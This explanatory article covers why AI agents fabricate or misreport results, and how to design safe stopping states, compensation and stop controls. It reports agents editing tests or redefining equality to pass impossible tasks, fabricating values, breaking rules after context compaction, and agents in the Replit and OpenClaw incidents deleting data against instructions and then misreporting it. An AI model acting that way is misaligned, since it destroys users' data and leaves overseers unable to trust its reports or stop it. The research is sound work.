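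An instruction to be honest doesn't help an agent that hasn't noticed the fault. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to fabricate a value, the overall fabrication rate fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, but with partial data it stayed at about 40%. Kraishan told two models to check whether each result was what they expected, but this made no measurable difference.

Sethi and colleagues got better results with a more specific instruction, which required the model to write a line before its answer stating whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED, and listed what counts as failure. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Adding the instruction to the standard prompts of three agent frameworks also helped, though CrewAI's rate was still 6.1%. But every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so the test can't measure how often the instruction would make a model reject good data.

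In a comparison of 3,600 responses from six models, *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) also found that models made fewer false claims of success when they followed a structured reporting policy. Most responses remained useful.

A runtime monitor can also check the answer. Kaynar and colleagues combined a second model with code that checks whether the values in an answer appear in the tool's output or follow from it. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrications fell to 10.8%. With partial data, fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a total computed from half the rows does follow from the rows the agent received.

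### Tasks with no legitimate solution

Some tests remove every legitimate way to finish a task. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the benchmark that supplied Kraishan's tasks, checks whether models recognize when not to call a function. In its missing-function tasks, the model lacks a function it needs and should report this instead of misusing another one. In its missing-parameter tasks, the user leaves out a necessary detail, such as a flight date, and the model should ask for it.

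In October 2026, LLM Reference's *BFCL* listed overall scores from 7.2 to 77.5 for 56 model variants. A model can score well overall and still fail to stop when a function is missing, because the multi-turn tasks, which include the missing-function tests, make up only 30% of the total.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents coding tasks whose automated tests contradicted the written specification. The instructions gave priority to the specification, so an agent could pass the tests only by cheating. In tasks based on real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong and 54% of the time when the tests contradicted each other. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the test or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

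Letting agents flag a faulty task for a person and stop reduced cheating on the contradictory tests. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. On simpler coding problems, the prompt's wording alone made a large difference. GPT-5 cheated in 92% of tasks under one of the looser prompts, but in 1% when told to stop and explain any flawed test.

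Cheating persisted in newer models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, detected a higher cheating rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI also acknowledged instances of cheating and fabrication. METR used its general suite of software tasks, so its result doesn't show how often the model cheats when it has no legitimate way to finish.

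### Instructions lost when a conversation is shortened

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When a long task approaches the limit, the software running the agent usually has a model summarise the work so far, then continues from the summary. Engineers call this *compaction*. The agent can reread its files afterwards, but it can't recover an instruction that existed only in the conversation if the summary omits it.

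Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. The first compaction summary omitted about one rule on average, and the tenth omitted about two, even though the summarising prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Averaged over all summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.51. Cheating began before the first compaction, so the omissions can't have started it.

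Salle and colleagues also examined 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about which features to build, but about 36% of those about how to work or what to leave alone. The agent can often infer a required feature from the half-finished program, but the files may contain no sign of an instruction not to touch a folder. Task scores don't reveal the loss, because an agent can finish the program without following the instruction.

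Agents can start breaking a rule once it disappears from their context. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. They never broke it while it was visible, but they did in 30% of trials after the conversation was compacted into a summary. In 81 compacted sessions examined more closely, agents broke the rule in none of the 18 whose summary kept it and in 40% of the 63 whose summary dropped it. Losing a rule mattered most when it was specific to the company. Models often refused to reveal personal data or delete a live database even without an instruction.

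Whether an agent follows a rule after compaction can depend more on the model that writes the summary than on the agent that reads it. An agent running GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of trials when GLM-5.1 also wrote the summary, but in 53% when DeepSeek wrote it. Chen reduced violations to zero by keeping the rule outside the summary and adding it back after every compaction.

### Two incidents

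In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin posted that a coding agent from the software company Replit had deleted his live database during a "code and action freeze". Fortune (2025) reports that the loss affected data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The freeze, whatever form it took, did not prevent the agent from deleting the data.

When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said that it had panicked after database queries came back empty, and that it had broken an explicit instruction. If so, the empty results prompted the deletion, and the agent still had the instruction but ignored it. But a model generates such an explanation after the fact, and it is not a record of why the model acted. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation described a way to roll back database changes, and an article quoted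 in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says Replit recovered the data. AI Incident Database's *Replit* page also lists reports that the agent had produced fake data and fabricated test results.

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent reportedly lost its user's instruction. OpenClaw is software that lets an AI model operate a user's accounts. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Screenshots described by Willison, a software developer and blogger, show Yue telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm while it continued to run commands. According to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*, Yue had to run to the computer and end the agent's processes by hand. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent "reportedly tried"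 to delete the emails.

The screenshots show what the agent did, but the explanation comes from Yue. Yue said the agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier removed the "be proactive" instructions from the agent's files but might have missed one. Compaction alone also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after receiving new messages to stop. The agent later apologised and acknowledged breaking its instructions, but that is weak evidence of the cause.

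A controlled experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes Yue's explanation plausible. An agent running gpt-oss-120b received a similar task and instruction in 100 sessions. It deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). It did so in only two of the 25 sessions (8%) whose summary kept the instruction.

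When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. The summary dropped the rule and may also have distorted the task. In one session, it turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional emails and spam. In wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. A separate program that extracted the instructions and added them back preserved more than 90%.

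### Why training favours finishing

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for completing a task. If success earns 1 and everything else earns 0, an attempt with probability *p* of success has an expected reward of *p*, so even a 1% chance of success is better than honestly reporting failure. If an invented answer sometimes gets past the automatic checker, training rewards that too.

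A model also gets little practice at stopping if nearly all its training tasks have solutions. If one task in 100 is impossible, and stopping there earns as much as solving any other task, a model that never stops can still earn 99% of the available reward. Sethi and colleagues point out that many tests score an invented answer and a truthful report of failure the same, because neither gives the requested value. None of the nine agent frameworks they audited specified in its prompts what a model should do when a tool fails.

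### Rewarding an honest failure

Developers can reward software agents for choosing a safe fallback, as they can with robots that learn to stop. If the reward is an amount *c* between 0 and 1, falling back is the better choice whenever the chance of success is below *c*. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that this often goes wrong in practice. In a maze with a distant goal and an easily reached safe square, two standard training methods with *c* = 0.4 soon produced agents that always went to the safe square. With *c* = 0.1, one of the methods produced an agent that almost never went there.

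The cause lies in how these methods learn. They compare the results of different attempts, so once a model nearly always falls back, it rarely produces a success to learn from. Arora and colleagues instead maximise

(1 − *c*) log *p*_S + *c* log(1 − *p*_E),

where *p*_S is the probability of success and *p*_E the probability of an error. If the model always falls back, *p*_S approaches zero and the first term falls without limit, so training keeps pushing the model to attempt the task. If it always makes errors, both terms fall without limit.

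On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut a small model's wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of problems. The model declined to answer at least 73% of problems, most of which it would otherwise have got wrong. Right answers fell by 3.1 percentage points, so it also declined to answer some problems it could have solved.

Caution can also improve performance. In Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, training with *c* = 0.5 raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut errors from 17.0% to 6.0%. A standard method with the same reward produced a model that avoided every mine but never finished a game.

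Arora and colleagues didn't test coding agents or long tasks, and their language models had at most 4 billion parameters. Their method also teaches a model to recognise when a task is too hard, but an agent with half a sales table may find the task easy and be confident of the wrong total. Training for that case would probably have to include silent faults, much as input dropout exposes robots to missing sensors. Developers would also need to retest whether the agent reports these faults after any further training, because *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that models' disclosure of failure is unstable under reinforcement learning.

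## What is a safe stopping state for a software agent?

A software agent can halt at once because, unlike a car, it has no momentum. But halting may leave its work in a bad state. If an agent stops midway through an order, it may have charged the customer without telling the warehouse to send the goods. If it stops while changing a database, half the tables may be in the old format and half in the new.

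A *safe stopping state* is a point at which an agent's work can halt without leaving damage or a half-finished change. It has to pass three tests:

- *The data are consistent*: each change is either complete or absent, and records that depend on each other agree.
- *Nothing continues unattended*: no scheduled job, helper agent or rented server keeps running without supervision, and no leftover lock keeps other people out.
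- *A person can see what the agent did*: a log shows which steps finished, which did not and how to resume.

The log should come from the software around the model, because the model's own account may be wrong, as it was in the Replit incident.

### Checkpoints and repeatable steps

A *checkpoint* is a saved state that the work can return to. It has to include both the agent's progress and the data the agent has changed. If engineers restore only the agent's memory, the agent may lose its record of paying an invoice and pay it again. Checkpoints also take up storage. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a design for controlling agents in business use, notes that saving an agent's state takes more resources as the amount of text in its context grows.

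An operation is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a price to $50 is idempotent, but raising it by $5 is not. A payment service can make payments idempotent by asking for a unique key with each request. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the earlier result without charging the customer a second time.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such keys help. It gave agents 12 business workflows, such as renewing a subscription, and cut off the service's confirmation after the change had gone through. With two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, simple retries duplicated an effect in 58% of trials. Of the runs that succeeded without the fault, 21% also succeeded with it. Adding keys raised this to only 33%, because just three of the 12 services recognised them. When all 12 did, the figure rose to 97%,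 with no duplicates.

The keys in these tests came from the task and the details of the call, so two identical calls within a task counted as one. This catches an accidental repeat, but an agent that owed a supplier the same amount twice would pay only once. Using a separate key for each intended payment avoids this.

Keys don't repair a change that stopped halfway. Sah and colleagues used four multi-stage workflows to compare simple retries with a method that checks the outside system's state before retrying. The figures are shares of the runs that succeeded without a fault.

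| When the fault occurred | Simple retry | Check, then retry |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change began | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43% | 75% |

The 26% came entirely from one workflow, a cloud deployment, where the agent could see that the new service was already running and only had to redirect traffic to it. In another workflow, a leftover lock file stopped the version-control program Git from working, and the agent had no step for repairing this. An agent therefore needs a way to see a half-finished change and a permitted way to fix it.

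### Sagas

Database engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when long transactions held on to parts of a database and delayed other users. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, so that other users' transactions could run in between. The system guarantees that either every step finishes or *compensating transactions* amend the part that has run.

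An online order could work like this:

1. Reserve the goods. The compensating step releases them.
2. Charge the customer. The compensating step refunds the money.
3. Book a courier. The compensating step cancels the booking.

If the courier booking fails, the system refunds the money and then releases the goods. It undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

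Compensation doesn't undo every effect of the original action. For example, another of the customer's payments may fail for lack of funds before a refund arrives. A compensating step can also fail, so it should be safe to repeat. It may also need the service that the agent has lost. If the payment service is down, the agent can't issue the refund, and the best it can do is record that the refund is due and tell a person.

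Researchers disagree about how an agent should find the right compensating step. *SagaLLM* (2025) describes a system that saves each step's inputs, outputs and reasoning, and uses them to work out what to reverse. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM prompts a language model to find the compensating operation for each tool, and the model may get it wrong. A developer can avoid that risk by specifying the compensating operation in advance, such as "refund" for "charge", but only for tools the developer knows the agent will use.

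Another system, STRATUS, has an "undo agent" that keeps a stack of executed actions and can reverse them. *POLAR* (2026) criticises both STRATUS and SagaLLM because people can audit a rollback only after it has run. This matters most when several agents share the same data. If one agent adds a column to a table and another fills it in, undoing the first agent's work also deletes the data the second agent entered.

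According to the *Five-Plane* paper, commercial workflow software such as AWS Step Functions and Camunda already supports sagas, but rollback is the part of the paper's design that current agent systems are furthest from providing. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### When a service or a supervisor goes silent

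A *circuit breaker* is software that blocks calls to a service after repeated failures. It might block them after five failures in a row, wait a minute and then allow one trial call. If that call succeeds, normal traffic resumes. If an agent calls an unresponsive service once for each of 1,000 records and waits 30 seconds each time, it will spend more than eight hours waiting. A breaker would return a clear error after two and a half minutes. But the breaker only counts visible failures, so a broken validation service that approves everything won't trigger it.

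Permissions that expire unless renewed protect against the loss of a supervisor. Suppose each permission lasts 60 seconds and the supervisor renews it every 20. If the supervisor's connection fails, the agent loses access within a minute, even if nobody can tell it to stop. The database or payment service should itself reject expired permissions, so that the stop doesn't depend on the model's behavior. A robot arm that moves only while a worker holds a switch works the same way.

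Shorter permissions stop the agent sooner but make needless stops more likely. If 1% of renewal messages go missing independently, the chance of losing three in a row is one in a million, but a one-minute network outage would block all three. Renewal also has to show that someone is still supervising, because a program that renews every permission automatically will keep an agent running long after its supervisor has left.

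A permission can also expire partway through a change, leaving the agent without the access it needs to finish or undo the change. Engineers can give a separate clean-up program a narrow permission that lasts longer, such as one that only lets it remove records from the unfinished batch. This problem seems neglected. *Always-On Agents* found no work that tested whether a system could undo a tool's effects after its authority had lapsed.

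### Acting without a check

When a check is unavailable, an agent can refuse the action by default or allow it by default. If an unchecked action is harmful with probability *p*, does harm *H* when it is, and refusing a good action costs *D*, refusing is better when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*.

Suppose an agent pays suppliers and its fraud check stops responding. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and loses $20,000, while delaying a genuine payment costs $2, the agent should refuse to pay, because the expected loss is $20 from paying and about $2 from waiting.

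Suppose an agent forwards reports of gas leaks to engineers, and the service that filters out duplicates goes down. The agent should forward every report. Even if a third are duplicates, each duplicate wastes only a few minutes, while holding back a report of a new leak could lead to deaths.

The estimate of *p* should come from periods when the fraud check is down. An attacker who knows that an agent pays by default may disable the check, and fraud will then be much more common than usual.

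### A migration that loses its validation service

Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database in batches of 500. A validation service checks each record as it arrives. The agent saves a checkpoint after each batch and keeps the old copies until the move is finished. The service stops responding after record 6,200, when 12 batches are complete and 200 records of the thirteenth have arrived. The agent can move or remove 50 records a minute, and one record in 100 contains an error that the service would catch.

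| Response | Records in the new database | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000, of which 3,800 are unchecked | About 38 undetected errors |
| Freeze | 6,200, with one batch incomplete | Related records may be split between databases |
| Undo everything | None | 124 minutes to undo and 124 to repeat |
| Undo 200 records | 6,000, in 12 complete batches | 4 minutes to undo and 4 to repeat |

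Undoing 200 records is the best choice here. It takes eight minutes and returns the agent to a point it has already checked. Freezing could leave a customer's account in the new database and their orders in the old one. Undoing everything would discard 6,000 good records and any changes staff made to them since the move.

Other facts could change the answer. If each record is independent of the others and the log is exact, the agent can safely stop after record 6,200 and resume at 6,201. If nobody is using the new database yet, the agent could continue and mark the remaining 3,800 records as unchecked for the service to check later.

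The agent should also check whether the service was working properly before it stopped responding. If one record in 100 has an error, a batch of 500 should produce about five rejections, and the chance of none is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If the last two complete batches had no rejections, the service had probably started approving everything, and the agent should go back to an earlier checkpoint.

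The agent should use the batch number to find the records it needs to remove, instead of counting back 200 from the last confirmation. If the confirmation for one more record went missing, there are 201 to remove, and counting back would miss one. The agent then reports that 6,000 records have moved and 4,000 have not, that work can resume at batch 13, and when the service stopped answering.

#### Choosing the batch size

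Smaller batches leave less to undo but need more checkpoints. For *N* records in batches of *B*, suppose each checkpoint takes *c* seconds, undoing and repeating one record takes *u* seconds, and the agent expects *k* interruptions during the job. An interruption comes halfway through a batch on average, so the expected extra time is

*cN*/*B* + *kuB*/2,

which is smallest when *B* = √(2*cN*/(*ku*)). At 50 records a minute, undoing and repeating a record takes 2.4 seconds. If a checkpoint takes 30 seconds and the agent expects one interruption, the best batch size is 500, with about 20 minutes of extra time. Batches of 100 would add 52 minutes, nearly all of it spent on checkpoints.

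### Actions that cannot be undone

Sah and colleagues classify the effects of an agent's actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. A refund compensates for a payment, but an agent that messages the wrong person can only send a correction, which the recipient may not see in time.

Developers can leave irreversible steps until last. In the migration, the agent should tell customers their new account numbers only after all 10,000 records have passed their checks. Developers can also hold outgoing messages for, say, ten minutes, so that anyone who notices a mistake can cancel them. The *Five-Plane* design requires explicit authorisation for any action that has no compensating step.

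Once an agent has taken an irreversible step, undoing earlier steps may make matters worse. If it has already told 500 customers that their new account numbers are in force, undoing the migration makes those messages false. The agent then reaches the nearest safe stopping state by completing the change for those 500 customers. Before taking an irreversible step, an agent should therefore confirm that it has everything it needs for the steps that follow.

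### Microsoft's draft code and the emergency brake

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models on 14 September 2026. Models must not resist correction or complete shutdown by authorised people (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). They must also keep to the goals their operators set, and any agents they delegate work to must honour shutdown instructions too. This last rule affects whether any work continues unattended after a shutdown.

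*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code also requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This would forbid an agent from changing file permissions that block its task, which one model did in the experiments described earlier. Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public consultation and plans to use a revised version to guide model development from 2027, so its effect on models' behaviour is still unknown.

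In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for an "emergency brake" that would let an authorised person pause or shut down a model mid-task. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports that he also wants the controls on what a model can do to sit outside the model, and every meaningful action to leave a tamper-proof record that people can read.

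A stop control that works mid-task may halt the agent after it has charged a customer but before it has ordered the goods. Letting the model clean up first would leave the data in a better state, but it would also give the model a reason to keep running after someone had told it to stop. If an attacker has taken control of the model, the cleanup could do more damage.

Separate software can resolve much of this conflict. The brake cuts off the model's access at once, and a simple program then runs the compensating steps that developers wrote in advance. When nobody suspects the model, a gentler stop could let it finish its current step within a time limit. Factory machines can similarly be stopped by cutting the power immediately or by braking under control before cutting it.

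### How far the comparison with driving goes

Agent developers can borrow the operational design domain from driving by stating which services an agent needs, how recent its data must be and what it may change. The migration agent's domain might require a working validation service. Losing that service would then count as leaving the domain, and the agent would have a planned end state to reach, just as a car has a mitigated risk condition.

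Companies also need to limit how many agents ask for help at once. If 400 agents lose the same service, their separate questions could overload the staff, much as the robotaxis' requests did in San Francisco. Software could group the questions into one report, and the agents could wait at their last checkpoints for a single answer.

Software, however, has no agreed list of stopping manoeuvres. The ISO standard can define a straight stop and an in-lane stop because roads and brakes work much the same way everywhere. "Return to the last checkpoint" means different things in a database and a payment system, and it may mean nothing for an agent that has sent a message. Each application therefore needs its own end states, and its developers have to test them separately.

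Physics limits how quickly a car can do harm, whereas a software agent can delete thousands of records in seconds. If a supervisor needs five minutes to notice a problem, an agent that deletes 100 records a second will have deleted 30,000. Limiting it to one a second would reduce that to 300, much as driving more slowly shortens a car's stopping distance. A rate limit doesn't help when a single action, such as emailing a confidential file, does all the damage.
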